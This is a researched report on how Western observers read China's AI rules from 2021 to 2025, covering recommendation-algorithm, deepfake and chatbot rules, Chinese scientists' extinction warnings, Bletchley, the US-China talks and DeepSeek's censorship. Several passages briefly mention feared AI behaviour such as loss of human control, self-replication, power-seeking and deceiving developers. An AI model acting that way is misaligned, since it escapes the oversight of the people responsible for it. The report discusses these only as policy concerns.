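# How Western views of Chinese AI regulation changed between 2021 and 2025

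## What did China's first AI rules say, and how did Western observers read them?

Between 2021 and 2023 the Chinese government issued three binding sets of rules on artificial intelligence, among the first anywhere. They cover the algorithms that choose what people see in an app, software that produces synthetic images, voices and text, and chatbots like ChatGPT. Observers outside China have disagreed about the rules' purpose ever since. Some think they serve mainly to keep information and politics under Communist Party control. Others think the Chinese authorities also want to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm, a view that gained ground in 2023 and 2024. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, discussion again centred on political control.

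Much of the three texts does not fit neatly into either reading. They also contain clauses on consumer protection, broadly defined, that shield users and workers from harms such as price discrimination, addictive design, deepfakes and unsafe work schedules. The early disagreement was mostly about how much weight those clauses deserve.

### The regulator and the word *anquan*

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led the drafting of all three sets of rules. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, traces the CAC to an office the government set up in 2011 to clean up the internet and coordinate official propaganda online. In 2014 the office merged with the staff of a Party committee chaired by Xi Jinping and took its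 present English name. Since 2018 it has been directly under the Party's Central Committee, and its director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

That history is the best circumstantial evidence for reading the rules as a tool of control. But national laws of 2016 and 2021 also gave the CAC wide powers over cybersecurity, data and privacy, so it does much of what a data protection authority does in Europe. The two roles are hard to separate in practice. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi $1.2 billion under those laws and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DigiChina's article suggests that politics probably weighed more than data security.

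Official Chinese texts use one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", which makes the rules harder to interpret in English. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that the "algorithm security self-assessment" companies must write could just as well be called a safety self-assessment. Translators have used both words. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), the draft chatbot rules require companies to provide "secure, stable and sustained services". The matching duty in the final version is to provide "safe, stable, and sustained services", according to the English text in the online policy archive AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Zou and Zhang, writing in English about the same measures, use both words together and describe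 risks to "information content safety and security".

That last phrase shows why choosing the right English word does not solve the problem. Content can be "unsafe" in this vocabulary because it is politically unwelcome, which is not what an AI developer in San Francisco means by safety. Counting how often "safety" appears in a translation therefore reveals very little, and the duties the rules impose are a better guide.

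### Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

The CAC published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. It issued the final text with three other agencies at the end of December, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover news feeds, search results, online prices and the software that dispatches couriers.

The rules impose political duties on companies. Article 6, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the final text, requires them to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", stock Party phrases for approved and upbeat material. Article 11 calls for such material on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows. Under Article 13, a platform that carries news needs a permit and may pass on news only from a range of outlets set by the state. A platform that finds unlawful information must stop its spread, delete it and report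 it.

The chapter on users has a different focus, which is protecting consumers and workers. Companies must let people switch off personalised recommendations, or at least opt out of targeting based on their individual characteristics, and must let them delete the tags used to profile them. If an algorithm has a major influence on someone's interests, the company must provide an explanation. Companies may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Firms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest and adjust the algorithms that set their hours and rewards. Other articles forbid designs that lead users into addiction or overspending, restrict what algorithms may push at minors, and ask companies to help protect the elderly from fraud.

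Sheehan's paper plausibly explains how one document came to cover all this. The Party began to worry in 2017, when ByteDance's news apps let algorithms decide what users saw, which weakened the Party's control over the news agenda. While officials and scholars worked on a response, Chinese journalists and academics were documenting the dangerous conditions of food delivery riders, and in 2021 the government began a crackdown on its big technology companies. Officials added clauses for each new grievance, so by this account public pressure shaped much of the content of rules that began as an effort to control information.

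The penalties fit poorly with the view that the rules were strictly about control. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 31 sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for companies that seriously breach, or refuse to correct breaches of, the duties on addictive design, the off-switch or registration. Article 32 refers officials to other laws for the duties on "positive energy" and approved news, as well as the duties to workers and shoppers. This is weak evidence about priorities, since those other laws may carry much heavier penalties.

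The rules also introduced the filing requirement that all later rules reuse. Services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization" must register their algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of starting up. They declare the algorithm's type and use and attach the self-assessment; Sheehan adds that they must disclose the datasets used for training. The filing is therefore mostly technical, even though it is required because of a service's potential influence over opinion. According to Sheehan, some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, and CAC officials reportedly showed little grasp of the technical details when they first met the companies.

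The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent promoted as a blander name for deepfakes. The CAC and two ministries finalised the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. The English text in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) contains the usual political requirements. Services must keep to "the correct political direction", may not harm the image of the nation, and must check both what users type and what the software returns. Users must prove their real identity. If someone uses a service to spread false information, the provider must "dispel the rumors" and tell the authorities.

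The rules also impose duties that many Western legislators would recognise. Providers must put a conspicuous label on synthetic faces, voices, text and scenes that could mislead the public, and nobody may remove it. Companies that offer face or voice editing must prompt users to get the consent of the person whose face or voice is edited. Labels can help both fraud prevention and censorship, and it is impossible to tell from the rules which purpose came first. The filing requirement applies here too.

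### The chatbot rules, before and after

ChatGPT immediately made the deep synthesis rules look dated, and on 11 April 2023 the CAC published severe draft rules on generative AI. Generated content had to reflect the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of values, and could not contain subversion, separatism or other prohibited material. It also had to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could promise. Three months later the CAC and six other bodies issued the final version, which took effect on 15 August.

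| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Within scope | Exempt, unless the service is open to the public |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers answer for its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take steps to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report; no deadline |
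| Security assessment and filing | Every service to the public | Only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the measures themselves |
| Core socialist values | Content must reflect them | Providers and users must uphold them |

In a law firm's note to clients, *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Mark (2023) found "a more supportive tone" in the final version. Sheehan, whose paper came out the same day as the final measures, added a line calling them "significantly less restrictive".

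Both are right, but as the last row of the table shows, officials relaxed requirements that were technically impossible or commercially painful and hardly changed the list of banned political content. They dropped a catch-all ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, and added bans on content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. They also limited the filing requirement to services that can influence opinion, so the lighter regime is, if anything, more concentrated on politics than the draft was. The protections against discrimination, misuse of personal data and infringement of intellectual property survived, though some of the wording became softer or vaguer. A technical standard later turned these general duties into concrete tests.

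None of the three measures has a clause on catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm from AI, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control. The closest match in Sheehan's list of Chinese governance documents is a set of ethical norms from September 2021, in which an expert committee under the science ministry said that humans should keep control over AI. Those norms were only guidance, so when the chatbot rules came out, binding law offered very little basis for the shift that *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) described a year later.

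### The first readers

The earliest Western specialists to comment saw the draft rules as more than a censorship law. Three of them gave their views in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China’s Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) on the day the CAC released the first draft in August 2021. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought much of it "common sense stuff", set aside the "positive energy" clauses as specific to China's controlled information environment, and spent most of her comment on whether the new user rights could work. She had doubts because the tags a user can delete are a small part of how a video app like Douyin (the Chinese TikTok) picks the next clip, and few people would turn off the feature that makes the app worth opening.

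Paul Triolo, then at the Paulson Institute, saw consumer protection as the main aim of the rules. Large platforms had used personal data to charge higher prices to loyal customers or people with expensive phones, and regulators were responding to the complaints. He thought even the "positive energy" clause partly reflected worry about harmful online experiences, similar to official complaints about video games.

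Rogier Creemers of Leiden University argued that the draft gave people rights as consumers and employees but deliberately gave them none they could enforce against the state, whose own algorithms it left alone. He said it also extended content control, since the state had long censored material and produced propaganda, and the CAC now wanted a say in what gets ranked first. Creemers noted that the draft's maximum fine for ordinary breaches, 30,000 yuan, was trivial for companies with billions in turnover. The final text raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan, which changes little. His reading seems the most useful of the early comments because it allows that a one-party state can sincerely want both to protect consumers from companies and to protect itself from those consumers.

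Press coverage was also mixed. In the Fortune article *Beijing's new algorithm laws are a global first*, Barrett (2021) wrote that Beijing was giving consumers more control while regulators were "also seizing more power for themselves", and quoted a lawyer who thought the rules were generally good for users. Barrett also wrote that opinion-shaping algorithms would need the CAC's approval. Creemers had described this requirement as registration, which is closer to the final text. Companies file after launch, and the authorities must accept a complete filing within thirty working days.

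In January 2022, just after the final version appeared, Sheehan argued in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022) that the new rules should not be dismissed as "a fig leaf" over human rights abuses, despite China's record of mass surveillance. He thought they would change how companies build algorithms, whatever one thinks of the government. He also pointed out that the CAC was only one of three bodies with a programme for AI. A think tank under the industry ministry was developing tests and certificates for "trustworthy" systems, and the science ministry was promoting ethics committees in companies. The CAC had the most power of the three and cared most about public opinion, so an observer who followed only binding rules would see the most political part of China's approach to AI governance.

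### Chatbots, the press and the Senate

The April 2023 draft drew far more attention, much of it focused on censorship. Chang Che's New York Times article, *China Says Chatbots Must Toe the Party Line* (2023), opened with the Party's tightening grip on the technology and its order that chatbots follow its censorship rules. Well into the article, Che reported that experts said the regulations "are not entirely about politics" and gave privacy and intellectual property as examples of other concerns.

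Che also had evidence from outside the draft. In early February an engineer named Xu Liang had released ChatYuan, one of the first Chinese alternatives to ChatGPT. It gave a bleak view of the Chinese economy and called Russia's war in Ukraine a "war of aggression". Within days the authorities shut it down, and in late April it was still offline while Xu trained a second model to catch "incorrect viewpoints". The shutdown came about two months before the CAC published the draft, so political control of chatbots did not depend on the new rules. This supports the view that the state was focused on control, but it is less clear evidence that the draft was.

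In *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, Huang and Curl, two American students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the coverage "relatively superficial". They complained that a Wall Street Journal article had focused on the demand for socialist values, which in substance went back to the 2016 cybersecurity law, and that Bloomberg had looked mainly at whether security reviews would slow the industry down. They considered the new elements to be the demands on truth and training data, the list of forbidden kinds of discrimination, and the duty to retrain a faulty model within three months.

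This was a fair description of the draft, but it looked less fair after the July text came out. The CAC dropped the new three-month deadline and weakened the new demands on truth and data, but kept the older values clause that the Journal had picked out. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant quoted in Che's article, was more accurate when she described the Chinese approach as acting first and revising later.

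The specialists' emphasis changed with the subject. In a second round of comments, DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Triolo wrote mostly about censorship. Keyword filters do not work on a chatbot that writes a new answer each time, so the state was pushing companies to build "political alignment" into the model itself. Triolo had led with consumers in 2021, but nothing suggests that he had since changed his mind about China. A chatbot that can talk about Tiananmen is a bigger political problem than a shopping app. Caroline Meinhardt read the draft as a move against the mass collection of personal data, while Creemers, who took political censorship for granted, was more interested in Chinese firms putting chatbots into cars and household goods.

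Politicians used the draft differently, as a warning that China was moving first. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, launched a plan for American AI legislation in the week the draft came out. The Senate Democrats' press release, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the draft "a wake-up call to the nation" and warns against letting China "write the rules of the road". Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported the same worry about falling behind while China shaped the rules for AI. The release doesn't mention any of the draft's clauses, on censorship or anything else.

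American opponents of regulation had been using China in the opposite way. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, said in 2021, the year of the first rules, that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) quoted that line to rebut it in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs that June. They mainly argued that fear of Chinese AI was a poor reason not to regulate AI in the United States. Their reasons were that Chinese language models were two or three years behind, as estimated by Chinese researchers they had spoken to, and depended on American research and chips.

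The burden of Chinese rules was part of that case. Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Beijing's approach to generative AI looked "so heavy-handed that it could prove a real impediment" to Chinese firms, citing the duty to dispel rumours and the draft's requirement that output and training data be truthful. They treated censorship as an additional burden. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen protests. Within weeks, the final measures had removed or softened some of the heaviest duties on their list. Chinese developers still worked under tighter rules than American ones, but the prediction about how much this would slow them became weaker. Toner had found much common sense in the 2021 draft but thought the 2023 one excessive. She also sat on OpenAI's board at the time,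 so there was some overlap between China specialists and AI developers.

In a July 2023 paper, Sheehan wrote that international commentators tended either to dismiss the rules as irrelevant, arguing that Xi can ignore them at will, or to use them as a political prop, as he said Schumer had. He also gave specific evidence against the "rules of the road" fear. A government trying to lead the world on AI governance, he argued, would be unlikely to start with recommendation algorithms, which barely figured in the global debate, in a text that never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Chinese policy people also told him that going first had been a nuisance, because they had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act.

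Sheehan did largely agree that the rules were meant for control. He wrote that their "first, overriding goal" was to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, especially information control. The second was to deal with AI's effects on ordinary people, and the third was Chinese leadership in the industry. Unlike the press, he thought the second goal was real, and he traced particular clauses to the scholars and journalists who had pushed for them.

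Western observers therefore had no single starting view that later events could overturn. Someone who knew only the headlines of April 2023 might well have seen the talk of Chinese AI safety later that year as a reversal. Creemers and Sheehan would not have, since neither had thought the rules were only about control. It is much harder to say how common each view was. Huang and Curl cite two articles to support their charge that coverage was superficial, and Sheehan bases his on one senator and a general impression. None of them counted articles or surveyed opinion, so any claim that views changed has to start from what particular people wrote.

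## Why did some Western observers begin to credit China with an interest in safety in 2023 and 2024?

In the autumn of 2023, some of China's best-known computer scientists signed warnings that AI could lead to human extinction. Over the next year, the Chinese government signed an international declaration on catastrophic risk, held talks with the United States about AI safety, and agreed with it that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some Western researchers and officials concluded that Beijing wanted to prevent serious harm from AI as well as control information. Others thought its statements about safety were tactical.

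Nearly all of this evidence comes from diplomacy, science and Party documents rather than binding regulation, and none of it required Chinese companies to test models for dangerous abilities. The binding rules still dated from 2021 to 2023 and worked much as before. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), companies registered 238 chatbots and image generators in 2024, through a process that tested for banned content, discrimination and other domestic concerns.

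### The scientists' warnings

A few Chinese researchers had voiced such worries before ChatGPT. In 2021 Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) and the danger that it might start improving itself. He and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan later pointed out that Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. The session was in 2018, before the paper, so it is evidence of Gao's standing but not of what the leaders heard about extinction.

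A far more prominent warning came in October 2023, when *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) said that unchecked progress could lead to "a large-scale loss of life and the biosphere". Four of the 24 original authors worked in China. The best known was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, as do Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Another, the policy scholar Lan Xue, chaired the committee that had written the 2021 ethical norms on human control of AI. The paper called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and on governments to be ready to halt the development of dangerous systems.

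Yao had also helped convene the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford that same month. Their joint statement, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), was blunter than the paper. The signatories, who included Yao and three other leading Chinese scientists, believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to register the most capable models, including open-source copies, and to shut down any system that crossed agreed red lines.

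Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, was unsure how to interpret the paper. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that the Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions and demands, so he suspected that the Chinese authors had cleared it with officials first. If they had, the officials might share their worry, or taking part in the safety debate might help Beijing in other ways, at the very least by buying time for China to work on its own AI.

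Drexel made clear that he was guessing about the clearance. His idea that a warning from scientists would buy China time also depends on American developers slowing down, which neither the paper nor the joint statement could force them to do.

### Xi's initiative and the Bletchley summit

That October, Xi himself announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, at a forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The official text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), acknowledged that AI brings "unpredictable risks" and asked countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. It also called for testing based on levels of risk and asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Sheehan thought the last phrase mattered because it echoed the 2021 ethical norms and now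 had the backing of the top leadership.

The initiative also dealt with access to technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", which must mainly have meant American limits on the sale of advanced chips. The US Commerce Department had tightened those limits the same week. The ministry also wanted AI shared on open-source terms, whereas the scientists near Oxford had asked governments to keep a register of open-source copies of powerful models. A government could do both, but the difference in emphasis is some evidence that the scientists were not simply delivering an official message. The initiative set out principles for all countries but placed no obligations on any of them, including China.

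The British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak defended the invitation, arguing that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). His predecessor, Liz Truss, had objected in a letter to him that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Horsfall quoted the letter in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* and conceded that Truss might well be right, but still thought Sunak had been right to invite China.

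China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the summit and joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They listed misuse and loss of control among the dangers and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared understanding of the risks and develop policies to address them, while accepting that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances". The text has no deadlines or penalties, so a government could hardly break it. That weakens Truss's objection, but it also means that signing committed China to very little.

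Western specialists disagreed about the result. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University thought it important that China had come, because only China and the United States were major developers of frontier AI. Robert Trager of Oxford University argued that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger without becoming friends, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in 1968 to stop nuclear weapons spreading. Drexel thought anyone who saw the two countries growing closer was missing the larger contest over chips. He told Henshall that Wu had used his speech to defend the open release of AI models, which benefits China, and every nation's right to develop AI, which Drexel took as an allusion to the chip controls. In CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin mainly noticed in Wu's remarks how much Beijing expected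 AI to transform its economy.

China did not take part in everything at Bletchley. Horsfall reported that the hosts left Chinese officials out of one meeting on safety and security risks. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a narrower document from the second day, lists ten countries, the European Union and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not China. If the hosts never offered China a place, its absence doesn't show whether it was willing to cooperate. But the absence does lend support to one of Sheehan's explanations for why China attended, that Chinese officials feared being shut out of international rule-making and wanted to keep their seat.

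The invitation may have increased interest in AI safety inside China, whatever the government's motives. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later concluded that the Bletchley summit, together with Chinese signatures on an earlier global statement about extinction, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern there, though one that ranked below economic growth. Western governments and scientists were thus helping to create some of the Chinese interest they then observed.

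### What a group in Beijing reported

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that publishes in English on Chinese AI safety, describes itself in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, as an independent social enterprise with no affiliation to or money from any government. Its location gives it access to Chinese researchers and texts that few foreigners have, but also a reason to be tactful about the Party. Its mission includes promoting international cooperation, which is easier to argue for if China looks like a willing partner.

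Concordia AI published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023, and says its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other participants at Bletchley. The summary, which a reader reposted as *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, describes China's registration and review powers as "currently not used to mitigate frontier AI risks", though officials could adapt them. Chinese AI companies had been largely passive about such risks, and their public tests dealt mostly with truthfulness and toxic content. The report's evidence of change came from researchers. At least 13 notable Chinese labs had published work on AI safety within a year, and leading experts now discussed extreme risks openly.

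Later reports found more such activity. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI counted about 18 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety, up from about seven in 2023, and found that the number of key research groups doubled between May and December. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, sessions on safety and governance rose from 10 out of 133 to 15 out of 107. These figures are good evidence that the subject had become respectable among Chinese scientists, but much weaker evidence about the government, beyond showing that it allowed the work and helped sponsor the conference.

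Some Western listeners took away a more optimistic message. The introduction to the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, described AI safety and governance as "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". Ng began more cautiously. She said that influential people had argued that China didn't care about AI risks, and that she wanted to ask how much it did care and whether it would act.

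The scientists met again in Beijing in March 2024 for the second International Dialogue. Participants proposed banning AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. The group also met senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the proposal, according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The release does not name the officials or record any promise from them.

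In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, the US-based researchers Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements from the two countries and found that experts in both worried about self-improving systems and loss of control. They also found a difference in China, where the cybersecurity standards committee used the same technical document to urge companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves and to tell them to suspend anyone who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin had searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and warned that their method was not systematic, so their collection shows that the concern existed in China but not how common it was.

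### Two accounts of Geneva

When Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the CAC, the economic planning agency and the ministries for science and industry.

Each government then published its own summary. For the United States, National Security Council spokesperson Adrienne Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). She wrote that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but did not specify what misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, in a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs, does not mention misuse. It records a "stern stance" on American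 "restrictions and pressure" and a call for the United Nations to lead on AI governance, neither of which Watson mentioned. Keaten and Chan observed in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

The Chinese summary recorded that both sides saw risks as well as opportunities in AI, but neither government announced an agreement. Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus". Concordia was more hopeful and suggested that the delegates may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control, since the head of the US AI Safety Institute took part.

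Drexel had said after Bletchley that American diplomats were frustrated by China's habit of putting its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems. The Chinese complaint about chip controls fits that description, and the American complaint about misuse partly fits it too. The Geneva talks are good evidence that both governments found it useful to discuss AI safety, but we can infer little from them about what either would do about it.

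### One clause from the Party leadership

The Chinese text that most impressed Sheehan was the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years at which Party leaders set economic and social policy. The official English translation calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so neither translation shows what kind of safety the leaders had in mind.

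Sheehan's August 2024 article began with what Chinese leaders had previously meant by AI safety. For years they had wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but the context suggested they meant protecting national security and keeping the technology under Chinese control. Sheehan argued that extreme risks had been a marginal subject until ChatGPT prompted Yao and other senior scientists to speak out.

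Sheehan then explained why the scientists' opinions might reach China's leaders. Company executives dominate the American debate about AI policy, but in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help to develop policy. Clearer official statements followed the scientists' warnings, first in Xi's initiative and then at the Bletchley summit. He cautioned that attending the summit and signing its declaration were "still not definitive evidence" that the leaders were really concerned, since China had other reasons to go.

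Sheehan saw the plenum decision as a stronger sign because of where the clause appeared. It was in a part of the document about public safety, after food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and directly after a line on cybersecurity. A separate section covered the content that generative AI produces. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, not censorship.

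The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Content has its own section, so the clause was probably not about banned speech. But it comes right after cybersecurity, so it could refer to hacking or failures of ordinary software, which also threaten public safety. Official commentary didn't settle the question. One explainer listed jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan called the picture mixed and suggested watching whether China created or strengthened institutions to test advanced models. He also quoted a favourite saying of Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", as a reminder that catching up with the United States still came first.

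The argument is weakest where it claims that scientists influenced leaders. Official statements became clearer after the scientists spoke, but the leaders were also reacting to ChatGPT and to competition with the United States. A few weeks later, in the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Colville (2024) asked Sheehan how well top officials understood AI. "The answer is we don't really know," he replied. He thought Yao had their attention, partly because Xi had sent Yao a personal letter of congratulation, but he called the evidence circumstantial.

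The same interview suggests that the two Western views of China were partly about different institutions. Until mid-2023, Sheehan said, Chinese leaders had treated AI regulation as a matter of managing public opinion and left it to the CAC. Since then, he said, the Party's top bodies had taken a direct interest because they now saw AI as a matter of national power, and their discussions had come to include safety. Sheehan had expected the CAC to be more relaxed by 2024, but entrepreneurs in Shanghai told him otherwise. He found the regulator "still very, very hands-on", testing models constantly and changing its definition of unacceptable content from week to week. He kept his earlier account of censorship and added one about safety.

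### Nuclear weapons, and the talks of 2026

China's most specific agreement in these two years came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House summary, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. According to the White House transcript, he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he described the agreement as a basic principle to build on. He did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would honour the agreement.

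The promise had some significance even though nobody was planning to do what it ruled out. A reporter at the briefing pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a statement from a conference in Seoul that contained a similar rule about AI and nuclear launches. Sullivan would not speculate about what had changed. Either China had changed its position or it preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, and in both cases it accepted wording it could have avoided. However, the promise covers military command and does not address the risks from AI models that Yao and his colleagues had described.

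Trump's government returned to the subject after a summit in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account repeated the phrase "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

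## How did DeepSeek bring political control back to the centre in 2025?

The argument that China was interested in AI safety rested mostly on declarations, meetings and a clause in a Party document. In January 2025 Western readers got a Chinese product they could test themselves, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. It came close to the best American models and had reportedly cost far less to build. DeepSeek offered it in a free app and as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Within days the app topped the American App Store.

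Many new users asked about Tiananmen Square. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* recorded that the app avoided the question and sometimes deleted an answer it had already begun. Bloomberg's 30 January explainer, *DeepSeek Won't Address Tiananmen. Here's What to Know* (2025), used this refusal to introduce the company to readers. The Washington Times (2025) traced the app's answers to the 2023 rule on core socialist values. That rule had been in force for seventeen months, but few people outside China had used a chatbot subject to it.

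The view that China's rules serve mainly political control had never gone away. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, by the political scientists Pan and Xu, used 145 questions they had drawn up in June 2023. In December 2024, a month before R1, the American advocacy group American Edge Project put questions on six sensitive topics to three Chinese and three American models. In its brief, *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models*, the Chinese models mostly refused to answer, issued denials or deleted their answers, while the American ones answered in detail. The group had an interest in that result. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that Facebook, now Meta, was helping to set it up, and Meta's Llama was one of the three American models. The brief also asked lawmakers to avoid export restrictions on American AI models. One exception in its table was Alibaba's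 Qwen, which listed six ways in which China helps other governments strengthen authoritarian control.

### Three complaints in one

Critics of DeepSeek often mixed together three complaints: that it censored its answers, that it sent users' data to China, and that it was insecure or built on copied American work. Only the censorship complaint is directly about China's AI rules.

The early government restrictions were mainly about data. Ten days after the release, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, because the company had replied that European law did not apply to it. Australia barred the app from government devices in February, and South Korea suspended new downloads. TechRadar's *DeepSeek is "a profound threat" to national security and privacy* cites privacy and security as the grounds for the investigations and bans in many countries. The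 relevant Chinese laws are the general ones on cybersecurity and intelligence, which would also apply to a Chinese shopping app.

In April 2025 the US House of Representatives' bipartisan Select Committee on China put all the complaints about DeepSeek into one report. The committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to the state-owned company China Mobile, though it conceded that the extent of the transfer "remains unconfirmed". It also found that DeepSeek slanted its answers as Chinese law requires, had very probably trained its model on the outputs of American ones, and appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips. The alleged copying would breach OpenAI's terms of service and the chips are a matter of American export law, so neither is evidence of how Beijing regulates AI.

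The committee wrote that Congress had so far focused on data and security, and that Americans should also know about the censorship. But eight of the ten items under its first recommendation deal with export controls and access to computing power, and the last would stop the federal government from buying Chinese models. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, quoted the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, who pointed out that American models "also ingest all of our data" without telling users what becomes of it.

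### The 85 per cent

As evidence of censorship, the committee wrote that DeepSeek had "been reported" to alter or suppress its responses on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), left out the restriction to politically sensitive topics and applied the claim to "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses".

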